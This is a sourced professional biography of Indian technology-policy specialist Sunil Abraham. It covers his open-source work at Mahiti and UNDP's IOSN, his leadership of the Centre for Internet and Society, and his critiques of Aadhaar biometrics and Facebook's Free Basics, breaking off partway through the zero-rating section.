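# Sunil Abraham: a professional biography

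## How did Sunil Abraham come to work on open-source software for charities and the UN?

Sunil Abraham is an Indian technology-policy specialist. In 1998 he started Mahiti, which built open-source software for non-profit organisations in Bangalore (now Bengaluru). From 2004 to 2007 he managed a UN network that promoted open-source software across Asia and the Pacific. In 2008 he co-founded the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation in Bengaluru. He has worked on public policy for Facebook India, now Meta India, since October 2020.

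Much of the record of Abraham's early career comes from him. The fullest account, the Centre for Internet and Society's *Sunil Abraham*, is his own CV from about 2011. The newspaper profiles draw heavily on interviews with him. Some of his working emails from 2004 to 2006 survive in mailing-list archives and are better evidence of what he was doing at the time.

### Free software and open standards

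Free and open-source software (FOSS) is software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Its developers publish the source code, the text that programmers write and that a computer turns into a working program. A company that sells proprietary software normally keeps its source code to itself and charges for copies. A small charity can use a FOSS program without paying for the copy and rewrite the parts that don't fit its needs, though the rewriting may be expensive. The best-known FOSS program is the operating system Linux, which became the basis of Abraham's early work.

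An open standard is a published technical specification that anyone may implement, so that different programs can exchange data. HTML, the format of web pages, is an open standard, so any firm can write a browser that reads it. In December 2004 Sunil Abraham argued for open standards in an email seeking an author for a short book about them. He argued that customers who keep years of records in one vendor's private format find it very hard to switch to another vendor, whether the new one offers proprietary software or FOSS. Abraham thought this lock-in led to monopoly and was at odds with a free market. He also complained that many public bodies, required by new laws to publish information, did so in formats that people could open only with expensive software, bought or pirated.

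FOSS and open standards are separate, since a proprietary program can also follow an open standard. Hoe (2006) drew the same distinction in *Free/Open Source Software*, the book that Abraham's email was meant to lead to, and argued that FOSS and open standards both reduce dependence on one vendor.

### From Samuha to Mahiti

Abraham took a degree in industrial and production engineering at the Dayananda Sagar college in Bangalore. In 1993, during his second year, he set up a secular student group called Students for Peace. A crowd had demolished the Babri mosque in Ayodhya the previous December, and riots had followed in Bombay. According to the Centre for Internet and Society CV, the group brought 5,000 college and school students to MG Road, in central Bangalore, for a peaceful candlelight demonstration. Sen (2014) gave the same figure in *Sunil Abraham*, a profile for the newspaper Mint,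 but Abraham may well have been the source both times.

According to *Worldwide Webmaster*, a Bangalore Mirror profile (Madhukar, 2014), a factory turned Abraham down after he graduated in 1995, and he then met T. Pradeep, the director of Samuha. Samuha was a rural-development organisation in the Indian state of Karnataka that also incubated new social enterprises. Pradeep asked whether Abraham knew anything about the internet. He didn't, and Pradeep offered him a job on condition that he learn.

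The newspaper story leaves out a year. In his CV, Abraham lists a job at a print design studio, Scene Designs, in 1996, and says he joined Samuha in 1997 as webmaster for an online fundraising campaign. *Sunil Abraham Timeline*, a page on an archive site devoted to him, gives 1996 as the year he joined Samuha. The CV is the better guide because it accounts for the time in between. By 1998 he was running Samuha's computer department.

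Samuha then turned that department into a separate organisation. Abraham told Varma (2014), who profiled him for The Hindu, that Pradeep handed over Rs 14 lakh (1.4 million rupees, roughly US$33,000 at the time) and asked the team to create Mahiti to sell affordable IT services to India's charities and other non-profits. "I just came into the picture to fulfil someone else's dream," he said.

Sources disagree about whether Abraham was Mahiti's founder or co-founder. He uses "founder" in his CV. The archive site's *Mahiti Infotech* says he started it with "other partners", and also calls Sreekanth Rameshaiah a co-founder. Rameshaiah joined as chief technology officer in December 1999 and became chief executive in 2006. "Founder" seems fair for Abraham, who led Mahiti from its first day, as long as it is clear that Samuha had the idea and provided the money. Mahiti was not incorporated until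 3 July 2002, according to the archive site.

### How Mahiti worked

The best description of the early Mahiti is *Sunil Abraham* (1999), a profile by Ashoka, a US non-profit that supports social entrepreneurs. Ashoka wrote it when it elected Abraham to a fellowship, so the profile is partly promotional and much of it describes plans, but it is specific about money.

Mahiti first earned its income by selling email connections to charities at low rates. The following year, commercial providers cut their prices, and selling email no longer made business sense. Mahiti then gave email away and concentrated on web applications. By the time of the profile, it had connected fifty organisations to email, given thirty of them free web pages that they could update themselves, and designed more than ten applications to meet clients' requests. One, of a kind that commercial firms had little reason to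 build, was for Mahila Samakhya, an organisation working with village women who could barely read. Its field workers used Kannada menus to enter their monitoring data in Kannada, the main language of Karnataka.

Bangalore Cares, a website and printed directory for raising money from the public in Bangalore, was a joint venture with a consultancy and Rotary. Local companies and voluntary organisations paid part of the cost. A planned all-India version still lacked funds.

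Mahiti started with Microsoft's Windows NT and switched to Linux after the company Red Hat made Linux easy to install on desktop computers. Linux would have appealed to poor clients because there was no licence fee for each machine, and code written for one organisation could be adapted for another. Abraham's examples were an inventory system for an association of disabled people and a database of profiles for a charity working with rag pickers. Mahiti also meant to release its knowledge-management program and the source code free on its website, so that outside developers could improve it. Charities would pay Rs 200 (under US$5) for a training module on CD, while Ashoka put the price of a commercial equivalent at more than Rs 200,000.

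That thousandfold gap somewhat overstates the method's savings. The Rs 200 didn't cover the work of adapting the program or a computer, which Mahiti required its clients to have already. Mahiti kept the cost of the adaptation work down by hiring talented beginners at low salaries, training them, and replacing them when they left for better-paid jobs. A volunteer programmer in America reviewed code and security, and a volunteer system designer in England checked design documents. The low prices were therefore due partly to free licences and partly to people accepting less than the market rate.

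Free code also didn't solve the problem of Indian-language fonts. Abraham told Ashoka that putting the type on a website was the easy part and that "the biggest hurdle is the lack of standards". He wanted Indian languages to have an equivalent of ASCII, the common code that lets any computer read English letters. Open standards seem to have entered his work here, as a practical problem for a small software shop, some years before he advised ministries on them.

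The evidence for Mahiti's results comes mainly from Abraham himself. In his Centre for Internet and Society CV, he reports that Mahiti had directly served over 500 organisations in nine years, with 40 staff. Elsewhere, the CV gives the workforce as "more than 50 engineers". The passage with the smaller number is probably older text that he never updated, since nine years from 1998 is 2007. The CV includes no client list to support the figure of 500.

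### Two fellowships

Ashoka elected Abraham a fellow in 1999. His CV gives the purpose as "to explore the democratic potential of the Internet", and he used nearly the same words to Varma fifteen years later. Ashoka's profile describes the purpose more concretely, as affordable and effective web services for the Indian voluntary sector. It also supports the broader phrase, describing his hope that the internet would let citizens' groups share knowledge and reach the public for funds. In a 2024 post reproduced in *Ashoka Fellowship of Sunil Abraham*, he credited the award with giving Mahiti standing, writing that many things would have been much more difficult "without the credibility".

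The other fellowship came in 2003 from Sarai, a programme of the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies, a research institute in Delhi. According to Abraham's CV, it was for FOSS advocacy within the Indian voluntary sector, which was slightly unusual for the scheme. When Sarai (2002) invited applications for small grants of up to Rs 60,000, it wanted people to write socially useful programs and release them under a free licence, and it later described its free-software fellowships as support for programmers developing applications. Still, an advocate would not have been badly out of place, since Sarai's *FLOSS*, a history of this work, covers at least 30 fellows over several years and a good deal of translation and community-building as well as coding.

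### The International Open Source Network

Abraham told Varma that a talk he gave on free and open software at a meeting of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) led the agency to hire him as a consultant. He managed the International Open Source Network (IOSN), a UNDP project promoting open-source software in the Asia-Pacific region, from June 2004 to June 2007 according to his CV, though the archive site lists July 2004 as the start. He did not leave Mahiti to take the job. In his 2004 email signature, he described himself as on sabbatical with the UN. This fits his CV, which shows his Mahiti post continuing, better than the archive site, which shows his directorship ending that year.

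IOSN had a small secretariat and funding from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). It covered 42 countries and could reach them only by working through other people. By October 2006, it had a base in Bangkok and regional centres in Manila, Suva and Chennai (Abraham, 2006, *Request for Peer Review*).

An undated article in eGov, written from IOSN's side around 2004, describes the work. IOSN had a website with a community of more than a thousand members. The secretariat was collecting free programs to mail on disc to non-profits in countries with poor internet connections. It was also preparing a "live CD", which starts Linux from the disc without writing anything to the hard drive, so that nervous users could try it and go back to their old system. With the University of the South Pacific, it planned twenty grants of US$900 each for software projects in the Pacific islands.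 Some of this work predates Abraham's time there, including the network's first regional consultation, which drew more than 50 policymakers and practitioners from 20 countries to Kuala Lumpur in February 2004.

Abraham's clearest personal contribution is to the primers, short non-technical books for officials and development workers. UNDP-APDIP's *Free/Open Source Software* (2004), a general introduction, opened the series, but Abraham doesn't claim credit for it. His CV lists him as editor of seven others, on education, government policy, localisation (adapting software to local languages), open standards, licensing, network security and open content. Most of the authors came from the region, including Malaysia, Taiwan, Thailand and Nepal.

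IOSN produced these books somewhat as programmers produce free software. The terms Abraham circulated for the open-standards volume allowed the author 22 weeks and three drafts before the final one. The secretariat would comment on the early versions, and outside experts and the public would comment on a later one. The fee was US$3,000, payable only when UNDP accepted the final text. UNDP kept the copyright but released the book under a Creative Commons licence that let anyone reuse it with credit.

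When Sunil Abraham (2004) asked for comments on the licensing primer, he reported that Richard Stallman and Eric Raymond, two of the best-known figures in free and open-source software, had already given feedback. By 2006 he listed 39 past reviewers. Lawrence Liang of the Alternative Law Forum in Bangalore wrote the last primer Abraham listed, on open content. Suber (2006), who ran a news blog on open access to research, found it interesting that UNDP held the copyright and the licence was open, while the publisher was Elsevier, a large commercial company. It is much harder to establish how many officials read any of the seven primers or changed a purchasing decision afterwards.

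Meetings took up much of the rest of the job. In *Asia Source*, Abraham announced the event of that name as a "tech camp for the voluntary sector". About 120 people attended it in Bangalore in early 2005. Mahiti hosted it with two other non-profit technology groups, and UNDP was among the donors, so his two roles overlapped there. IOSN co-organised the sequel in Sukabumi, Indonesia, in January 2007. It also helped run Asia Commons in Bangkok in June 2006, a month after a regional policy dialogue on open standards in the same city. Abraham also worked on a television documentary, by his own account as lead interviewer and script consultant. BBC World showed it in May 2006, and a 40-minute version, *The Codebreakers*, was released on DVD with UNDP-APDIP's *Breaking Barriers* (2006), a book of FOSS case studies.

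After IOSN, Abraham worked from September 2007 to June 2008 as acting coordinator of ENRAP, an electronic network for rural-development projects in Asia and the Pacific. IDRC ran the network with the International Fund for Agricultural Development, the UN agency that financed the projects, so that project staff could share what they had learned.

### Advice to governments

"I cut my policy teeth in the UN," Abraham told Varma, and the contacts he made there led to work for governments. In April 2007 he spoke at a workshop on electronic government in Moldova. That September the UNDP office there contracted him to help the government set out a policy on open standards and FOSS. According to the Centre for Internet and Society CV, he was to meet the main ministries, write a review of practice elsewhere and a policy paper, present both at a workshop, and revise them. In the same months he spoke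 about FOSS at events in Delhi organised by India's home ministry and police bodies.

Sen reported that Moldova's parliament did not approve the policy, but that a similar one Abraham wrote for Iraq became law. Sen's profile gives no title or date for the Iraqi law and rests largely on an interview with Abraham. Abraham's CV lists a series of meetings in Iraq in January 2011 about a government interoperability framework, the set of standards that lets departments' computer systems exchange data. Madhukar dated the Iraqi policy work to 2012 and credited it to CIS. Abraham therefore very probably advised the Iraqi government, but confirming that his text became law would require the law itself. His next client was Myanmar, for which, as of August 2014, he had yet to write a national policy on open data, meaning government data that anyone may reuse.

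## What did he build and run at the Centre for Internet and Society?

Abraham's job at ENRAP ended in June 2008, and by July he was running CIS. The idea for CIS came from Lawrence Liang, the Bangalore lawyer who had written IOSN's primer on open content, and the first money from the philanthropist Anurag Dikshit, as Sen reported in the Mint profile. Mahiti had begun in much the same way ten years earlier, with Abraham building an organisation from other people's idea and money.

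In his Centre for Internet and Society CV, Abraham calls himself the founder. A later biography for the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference, uses "co-founded", which seems fairer to Liang. His first title is also a little uncertain. His CV lists him as executive director from July 2008, but an early speaker biography gives his title as "Director Policy".

CIS is a registered society, a common legal form for Indian non-profits. Abraham dates the registration to August 2008 in his CV. CIS's annual report for 2018–19 gives the date as 4 July 2009, but the registration number next to it ends in "08-09", which looks like the Indian financial year from April 2008 to March 2009. The printed year is therefore probably a mistake, and CIS probably registered on 4 July 2008.

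Three colleagues formed the core team with Abraham. Nishant Shah studied digital culture and became research director, Pranesh Prakash worked on free speech and copyright, and Nirmita Narasimhan worked on access for disabled people. Abraham told Sen that they began as four separate fingers and later "started to punch like a single fist". He also said that he took a management principle from al-Qaeda, though he stressed that he had no sympathy for the group. The principle was subsidiarity, which leaves decisions to the people closest to the work, with a hub to connect them.

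### Staff and money

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) had 17 employees in March 2012, according to the archive site's summary of the CIS annual report for 2012–13. It also used 31 consultants that year, some of them organisations. One was Mahiti, whose board Abraham still sat on while running CIS.

By March 2019 the Centre was down to ten employees, or 36 people including consultants. Five of the nine employees named in that year's report worked in finance and administration, so consultants must have been doing much of the research. One consultant, Elonnai Hickok, earned more than Abraham.

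In 2012–13 the main donor was the Kusuma Trust, which Dikshit had co-founded. Other money came from the Ford Foundation, the Wikimedia Foundation (the non-profit behind Wikipedia), the Hans Foundation, the Dutch development organisation Hivos, the campaign group Privacy International and IDRC, which had also paid for much of Abraham's earlier work at IOSN.

Kusuma isn't on the list for 2018–19, and two Wikimedia grants come to Rs 9.3 million, about 46% of the itemised money. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *Centre for Internet and Society*, shows an award of US$225,000 over two years from October 2018 for research on cyber policy. CIS gave its total grants as Rs 26.7 million (roughly US$380,000), but the sixteen grants listed add up to Rs 20.2 million. Either the total is wrong or CIS left out about Rs 6.5 million of income, so a donor's absence from the list doesn't prove that the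 donor had stopped giving.

FactorDaily, a technology news site that interviewed Abraham for a podcast in 2018, said CIS had come through "a near-death experience" for lack of funds. CIS continued after he left. The Hewlett Foundation gave it another US$60,000 in September 2020 to help with the change of leadership, and it has posted accounts up to 2024–25 in its *Read Our Annual Reports and Audit Reports*.

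In November 2018 the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) published a statement about a serious allegation that a former intern had posted online against a serving director, and about wider workplace complaints. The statement did not name the director, who was not Abraham. The former intern had not filed a formal complaint, so CIS's committee on sexual harassment asked them to take part in an inquiry. The executive director told the accused director to stay away from CIS's offices and from anyone connected with the complaint. CIS also hired an outside firm, POSH at Work, to review the case and advise the executive director.

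### What CIS worked on

CIS worked in eight fields in its second full year, according to the archive site's summary of the centre's annual report for 2009–10. By 2018–19 it worked in six: accessibility, access to knowledge, openness, internet governance, telecommunications, and academic research on digital culture.

Some of this work continued what Abraham had done at Mahiti and IOSN. In 2012 CIS began a two-and-a-half-year project to adapt NVDA, an open-source program that reads the screen aloud to blind users, to 15 Indian languages. The Hans Foundation was its partner on the project, and Abraham sat on the seven-member steering committee. CIS also tested 7,800 Indian government websites against the international standard for making web pages usable by disabled people.

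The Wikimedia grant paid for recruiting and training people to write Wikipedia articles in Indian languages. CIS opened a Delhi office for the team, which ran workshops at universities and a Gujarati article competition for 200 pupils from ten schools. In telecommunications, Abraham co-wrote a brief in June 2012 on unlicensed spectrum, the radio frequencies, such as those used for Wi-Fi, that anyone may use without buying a licence. The brief presented them as a cheap way to connect remote villages.

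CIS's research on censorship probably reached the most people. In August 2012 Prakash analysed 309 items that the government had blocked over four days, and ten outlets, including the Wall Street Journal, quoted or reprinted the analysis. OONI measures internet blocking around the world, and its partner page *The Centre for Internet & Society (CIS)* describes later CIS studies of how Indian internet providers block sites and how closely their blocklists match.

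In the 2018–19 report, CIS described how it had tried to change policy through research for most of its first decade. It looked for a decision that the government was about to take and produced evidence aimed at that decision. CIS hoped this would earn it an invitation to join an official committee, which it called the "inside track". If no invitation came, it gave the research to campaigners or argued the case in newspapers and on television.

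CIS also claimed influence through the people and groups it had hosted. Three of its fellows later founded their own research organisations: the Internet Democracy Project, Digital Asia Hub, and the Centre for Communication Governance at Delhi's National Law University. CIS gave early support to the Indian chapter of Wikimedia and to Datameet, an open data community, and took around 50 interns a year. This is CIS's own account of its success, but because it names specific organisations, it is easier to check than most claims about influencing policy.

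### The A.P. Shah committee on privacy

CIS gained inside access to government policymaking at the end of 2011. The government was then building several large databases of personal information. The best known held the fingerprints and iris scans linked to Aadhaar, India's national identity number. India had no general privacy law to govern these databases, so the Planning Commission, which drew up the country's economic plans, set up a group of experts under A.P. Shah, a former chief justice of the Delhi High Court.

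The Planning Commission's *Constitution of Group of experts to deliberate on Privacy issues* (2011) gave the group three tasks: to study other countries' privacy laws, to analyse in depth how the government's own programmes affected privacy, and to suggest what a privacy bill should contain. The group eventually had fourteen members, including Shah. The others included the head of the authority that issues Aadhaar numbers, the head of the government's cybersecurity agency CERT-In, the president of the software industry's trade association, a television journalist and several lawyers.

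The Planning Commission first gave CIS's seat on the Group of Experts on Privacy to Prakash. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Meeting of the two Sub-Groups on Privacy Issues* (2012) shows that the commission was writing to Abraham by June 2012. A notice for the July meeting lists both men for a single place. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Seventh Meeting of the Group of Experts on Privacy Issues* (2012), about the September session that was to settle the text, lists only Abraham. An annex to the Planning Commission's final *Report of the Group of Experts on Privacy* records that Abraham represented CIS. The two men seem to have shared the seat for a while before Abraham took it over.

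It is harder to say what CIS wrote. The group split in two: one half reviewed foreign laws and the other reviewed Indian laws and bills. Members had to submit write-ups by 20 June and final drafts by 4 July, so CIS very likely drafted some of the text, but the group presented the result as joint work. For good practice on DNA databases, the group's endnotes cite a paper on CIS's website containing advice from two campaign organisations, GeneWatch UK and the Council for Responsible Genetics.

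The report recommended a single privacy law for government and business. Nine principles would bind anyone who collected personal data. An organisation would have to tell people what it was collecting and why, ask for their consent, collect no more than it needed, keep the data secure, and let people see and correct their records. Hickok (2012), in *Q&A to the Report of the Group of Experts on Privacy*, explained how the law would be enforced. An industry could write its own version of the rules if a privacy commissioner approved it. A person with a complaint would normally go first to the organisation, then to the industry body or the commissioner, but could go straight to court at any point. The commissioner could impose fines, but only a court could award compensation.

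The group left two large gaps. It allowed exceptions for national security and public order if each intrusion was lawful, necessary and proportionate. Datta (2012) reports in *Experts' committee moots law to protect privacy* that several members wanted the law to cover the intelligence agencies but lost the argument. The group also admitted that it had not done the in-depth analysis of government programmes that the commission had requested. That task was the closest to Abraham's own concerns because it would have meant examining Aadhaar closely.

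The government told Parliament that the group had submitted its report on 16 October 2012. According to *Nine-point code set out to safeguard personal information*, a news story reposted by the Centre for Internet and Society, a public handover followed two days later, and the report was due to go to the Department of Personnel and Training, which was already working on a privacy bill.

CIS had done enough work on privacy to earn one of the group's fourteen seats, including two years of research by its staff with Privacy International. A colleague held the seat before Abraham, who held it while the group was finishing its report. Sen's profile gives Abraham too much credit when it presents the report as the best example of his efforts yielding results.

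CIS drafted its own Privacy (Protection) Bill without waiting for the government to act, and planned six public round tables on the bill and the Shah report between April and August 2013, according to its *Report on the 1st Privacy Round Table meeting* (2013). The Data Security Council of India, an industry body whose chief executive had also sat on the Shah group, joined as a co-organiser.

No law came of the Shah report for a decade. In 2017 the government appointed another committee, under the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna, and The Hindu expected the Shah report to be one of its main guides. The Srikrishna Committee's *A Free and Fair Digital Economy* (2018) came with a draft bill, but the government introduced a different one in December 2019. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023, and CIS was commenting on the rules for implementing it in March 2025, according to the list of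 publications beside its *Navigating the Digitalisation of Finance*. The Shah report influenced the debate as a reference for later drafters, but it would be a stretch to call the eventual law an achievement of CIS, let alone of Abraham.

### Donors and independence

Two of CIS's donors had an obvious interest in subjects Abraham wrote about. One was the philanthropist Rohini Nilekani, who was funding CIS by 2014. Her husband, Nandan Nilekani, had led the Aadhaar project, which Abraham had been publicly criticising since at least 2010. Sen and FactorDaily both remarked on the irony.

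There is no sign that her money softened his criticism of the project. Sen called him an outspoken critic of it in 2014, and FactorDaily still called him a vocal one in 2018, when it also named her among CIS's top donors. She isn't on the itemised list of grants for 2018–19, but Rs 6.5 million is unexplained that year, so her absence doesn't show that she had stopped giving.

The Wikimedia money is a more difficult case because Abraham also wrote about zero-rating, which lets mobile customers use chosen websites or apps without paying for the data. Wikipedia benefited from it on many networks and was also part of Free Basics, Facebook's package of free websites. When Abraham and a colleague wrote about the subject in the Asian Age, a note under their names disclosed that CIS received about US$200,000 a year from the Wikimedia Foundation and that Wikipedia was itself zero-rated.

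The disclosure was proper and quite specific. It let readers take the conflict of interest into account, but did not remove it. The grant was for Wikipedia editing, not telecommunications policy, but losing a donor of that size would almost certainly have harmed CIS. By 2018–19 CIS was also taking money from Facebook India, though only Rs 690,000 (about US$10,000), or 3% of the itemised grants.

Abraham answered more broadly that CIS had no official position for a donor to buy. He told FactorDaily that when people asked for CIS's position on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, he always replied with a joke about the Kama Sutra: "We're a collection of many positions." FactorDaily confirmed that people inside CIS had disagreed during the dispute over Free Basics. In its 2018–19 annual report, CIS described its resolve "not to take institutional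 positions" and said this let it work equally easily with activists and industry.

The staff's public disagreements with each other are decent evidence against the charge that donors dictated conclusions. But donors can also influence which questions an organisation studies, and the disagreements are weaker evidence against that. CIS relied largely on project grants, so a subject without a funder was presumably much less likely to get a researcher.

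### Standing with the government

CIS did not list officials among the people it worked with easily. Dharmakumar (2016), writing for the business news site The Ken, reported that CIS had "lost much of its cachet with the government" some time before. Unnamed sources told Dharmakumar that this was because they found CIS's submissions to the government "antagonistic" and because CIS had leaked CERT-In notices about blocked websites. Four years earlier, the head of CERT-In had sat with Abraham on the Shah group.

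The article was more favourable to Abraham than to CIS. Dharmakumar wrote that people still saw him as resourceful, agile and passionate, and CIS as an organisation that kept up with technology policy.

Abraham had given Sen a more positive account in 2014, saying that governments often asked for CIS's help on copyright and internet law, but mostly "through back-channels and informally". Both accounts may be true. Officials can consult a critic privately and still keep him off their committees, and the relationship may have worsened between 2014 and 2016. CIS kept sending comments to ministries, including responses in 2018–19 to a draft law on health data and to draft rules on websites' liability for what their users post. However, CIS itself ranks submitting comments below sitting on the committee as a way to change policy.

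### Board and advisory roles

Abraham has held several outside posts, most of them advisory. He sat on Mahiti's board while he was at IOSN and CIS, and a 2013 biography still lists him as a member. A speaker biography from about 2015 describes him as Mahiti's founder and director and a member of its advisory board. It also lists him on the advisory boards of Samvada, a Bengaluru organisation that works with young people, and ICFOSS, a free software centre set up by the state of Kerala. From September 2005 to June 2007, he was also on the board of the HIV and Human Development Resource Network, a non-profit that provided technical services to other organisations.

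Abraham was a "sub-board member" of the Information Programme of what was then the Open Society Institute from July 2005 to July 2009, according to his CV. Wikipedia has described him as a board member of the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's network of grant-making bodies, but his CV supports only the programme role. He reviewed grant proposals and advised on strategy for the programme, which gave away about US$5 million a year. Its director, Darius Cuplinskas, who had nominated him, called the sub-board a "global advisory board". The biography from about 2015 lists him as a current member of the programme's advisory board, so either he returned after 2009 or the text was out of date.

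In 2017 he was an honorary steward of the Shuttleworth Foundation, which funds fellowships for people working on open knowledge and technology. After he left CIS, the CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit in Geneva, published a profile of him. It mentions the advisory boards of Mahiti and Samvada but gives no title or dates for any role at the institute.

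## What are his main writings, and what do they argue?

While he ran CIS, Abraham wrote mostly newspaper columns, plus a few longer studies with colleagues. His fullest arguments are about Aadhaar, zero-rating and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI).

Abraham's longer works came first. His chapter "Open standards" appeared in the 2008 edition of Global Information Society Watch, a yearly report by civil-society groups, and brought the subject of the IOSN primers to an international readership. In 2009 he and Nishant Shah wrote "Digital Natives with a Cause?" for Hivos. It reviews research on young people who grew up with digital technology and proposes a framework for studying how they use it to bring about social change.

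With Glover Wright and Shah, he also studied how far Indian public bodies released data that others could reuse. The study appeared on SSRN, a site for sharing research papers, in June 2012. In 2017 Oxford University Press published a chapter he wrote with Elonnai Hickok on how the Indian state obtains data that private companies have collected. He also takes up that question in his work on Aadhaar.

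### Aadhaar

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, uses fingerprints and iris scans for identification and authentication. Identification happens at enrolment, when UIDAI compares a person's scans with every record in the database to check that the person doesn't already have a number. Authentication happens later, for example when the person gives the number and a fingerprint to collect a subsidy, and UIDAI compares that fingerprint with a single stored record. Abraham thought biometrics worked badly for both, for different reasons.

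He made the case in "Aadhaar by Numbers", a public seminar at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy in New Delhi on 29 April 2016. According to the abstract, in Krishna's *Aadhaar by Numbers* (2016), he also planned to criticise "open washing", meaning UIDAI's use of free software and open standards to look more open than it was. Abraham's figures are in *Numbers of security*, a 2016 essay that the institute keeps with its papers.

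Abraham objected to using fingerprints for authentication because they make poor passwords. A stolen fingerprint can't be replaced the way a bank replaces a stolen PIN. People also leave fingerprints on things they touch, and Abraham wrote that a candle and Fevicol, a common Indian glue, were enough to make a false finger that would fool a scanner. He also argued that anyone who put their own fingerprints online could plausibly deny every transaction made with them, so the government would need cameras to prove who had been there.

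Identification is prone to false matches because the database is so large. Each new applicant has a tiny chance of falsely matching any one stored record, but the computers compare them with hundreds of millions of records. When UIDAI held 84 million records, it tested this with 4 million checks and wrongly flagged 2,309 people as duplicates, according to slides published by NIST, the US standards institute. That is about 0.057%, which UIDAI rounded to 570 per million.

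Abraham relied on his CIS colleague Hans Mathews to work out how the chance of a false match would rise as the database grew. Mathews's *A request for specifics* (2016) gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of a false match with one record and *k* is the number of records. UIDAI's test result makes *p* about 6.9 in a trillion. With a billion records, the formula gives about 0.00685, which is the 1 in 146 that Abraham quoted. With 1.2 billion, it gives the 1 in 121 that Mathews (2016) reported in *Flaws in the UIDAI Process*.

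So UIDAI's rate of 570 false alarms per million applicants would rise to about 6,850 per million once the database held a billion people. The higher rate applies only to people who enrol at that point, since earlier applicants were checked against a smaller database. Over the whole first billion, the same arithmetic gives about 3.4 million false alarms, or roughly 1 for every 290 applicants.

UIDAI replied in *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016) that Mathews had made "serious mathematical errors" and that the problem was "non-existent". It added that staff checked the computer's matches by hand, so nobody would lose their number because of a false match. Pranesh Prakash defended Mathews in the Centre for Internet and Society's *Glaring Errors in UIDAI's Rebuttal*. He pointed out that UIDAI itself had expected the error rate to grow, though not beyond "manageable values", and had never shown by how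 much.

Mathews and Prakash had the stronger mathematical argument. The formula assumes that false matches occur independently of one another, an assumption Mathews called standard in the field, and UIDAI offered no other estimate. But UIDAI was right that a false alarm is different from a refusal. The formula predicts how many cases would reach the reviewers, not how many they would get wrong. Abraham replied that the review was still unfair, because the affected person got no notice of it and no chance to be heard.

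He also doubted that the system could keep out "ghosts", invented people enrolled to collect benefits. Free software can generate artificial fingerprints, and he thought a dishonest operator could feed them in through the enrolment machine's cable. UIDAI's test, which missed only 11 of about 32,000 duplicates, did not measure this risk, because a made-up fingerprint wouldn't duplicate anybody's.

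#### The design he preferred

Abraham wanted the state to identify people by smart card. The card would hold a cryptographic key and sign each transaction, much as a chip-and-PIN bank card does. The state could then identify people only with their cooperation, whereas a good camera can capture fingerprints and irises from a distance without the person knowing. The government could also cancel a stolen card and issue another. If the government insisted on biometrics, the enrolment officer could sign them digitally and store them on the card, and a special reader could check them against the holder in case of doubt.

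Abraham's plan would not need a central store of fingerprints. At an earlier campaign event, described in the Centre for Internet and Society's *UID*, he compared keeping one to leaving a copy of your house key at the police station. *Aadhaar is very poorly designed. The technology needs fixing today*, apparently his column for The Hindu of 31 March 2017, proposes the same plan and cites Britain, which destroyed its own identity database in 2010.

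He accepted identity numbers and even surveillance, which he thought should be used "like salt in cooking". But he objected that Aadhaar monitored the poor, when politicians and officials were responsible for most large-scale corruption. He wanted politicians and officials to get numbers first, so that the public could follow each subsidy from Delhi down to the village council.

In January 2018 he made a more modest proposal in his Business Standard column "Fixing Aadhaar". (The Centre for Internet and Society's repost misprints the year as 2017.) A bank and a phone company would each receive a different number, or token, for the same customer, and neither would see the Aadhaar number. They then couldn't join up their records by matching numbers. An intelligence agency that wanted to combine databases would have to ask UIDAI for the matching tokens, which would put a check on surveillance.

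UIDAI would first have to cancel and replace every Aadhaar number that had leaked. It would also stop demanding identity checks that did not improve security or transparency, which Abraham believed was true of checks for mobile phone connections. He credited three computer scientists at IIT Delhi with suggesting tokens for Aadhaar in August 2016.

UIDAI's own token scheme, published in July 2017, let the companies generate the tokens. Abraham thought this placed far too much trust in them. His example was the phone company Airtel, which had diverted Rs 1.9 billion (about US$30 million) in cooking-gas subsidies into more than 3 million bank accounts that it had opened without customers' informed consent.

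Tokens are a big retreat from the 2016 essay, in which he wrote that no legal or technical fix could correct Aadhaar's basic flaws. They leave the central store of fingerprints in place. They were also much easier to adopt, since hundreds of millions of people already had Aadhaar numbers.

#### UIDAI's defence

Makkar (2017), in *No data breach, Aadhaar transfer saved Rs 50,000 cr*, reported that UIDAI denied any breach of the data on its servers. UIDAI said it had found no case of biometric misuse that led to identity theft and financial loss in seven years and more than 4 billion authentications. It put the government's savings at Rs 495 billion (about US$7 billion).

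UIDAI was judging its own system, and Abraham's column mentions accusations that three firms had carried out unauthorised transactions by replaying recorded data. Still, 4 billion authentications without a confirmed theft is some evidence that copied fingerprints were not yet a common method of fraud. It is weaker evidence about the central database, where one break-in would do permanent damage. Abraham had predicted that every centralised identity database would eventually be breached, but he admitted that this was hard to test, joking that he could go to his grave without worrying about being proven wrong.

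Within days of the column, UIDAI announced Virtual IDs, random 16-digit numbers that people could give out in place of their Aadhaar number. Abraham can't take much credit for the timing, because his column noted that UIDAI had said in November it was working on something similar. Two Mint columnists, in an article reposted by the Centre for Internet and Society, credited him with recommending dummy numbers. He objected that databases already containing Aadhaar numbers would stay as they were and that some agencies would keep full access, The Economic Times reported in *UIDAI Introduces New Two-Layer Security System to Improve Aadhaar Privacy* (2018). The Week, in *Aadhaar data breach proves design flaw*, similarly warned that the government could still combine databases without people's consent.

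### Zero-rating

Facebook launched Free Basics, then called Internet.org, in India in February 2015 with the phone company Reliance Communications. Abraham called it a "walled garden" because customers who couldn't afford data would see only the sites inside it. In an April 2015 column for the newspaper DNA, reposted by the Centre for Internet and Society, he argued that such schemes would let companies censor without legal authority, make it harder for new firms to reach customers, strengthen monopolies, and nudge people away from the rest of the internet.

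He wanted the walled garden partly opened, though, rather than banned. In the DNA column, he proposed requiring the phone company to open the whole internet to its users every other hour. By January 2016, when he spoke to The World for *Why Indians are turning down Facebook's free internet* (2016), he was instead proposing 100 MB of open internet for every 100 MB of Free Basics.

That month, Abraham (2016) also suggested a legal test in *Free Basics*, under which the regulator should prohibit phone companies from charging different prices for different websites, but allow exceptions that it could justify by their effects on access, competition, user choice and openness. He thought that a permanent ban on Free Basics made sense in the Netherlands, but that regulation might be enough in India.

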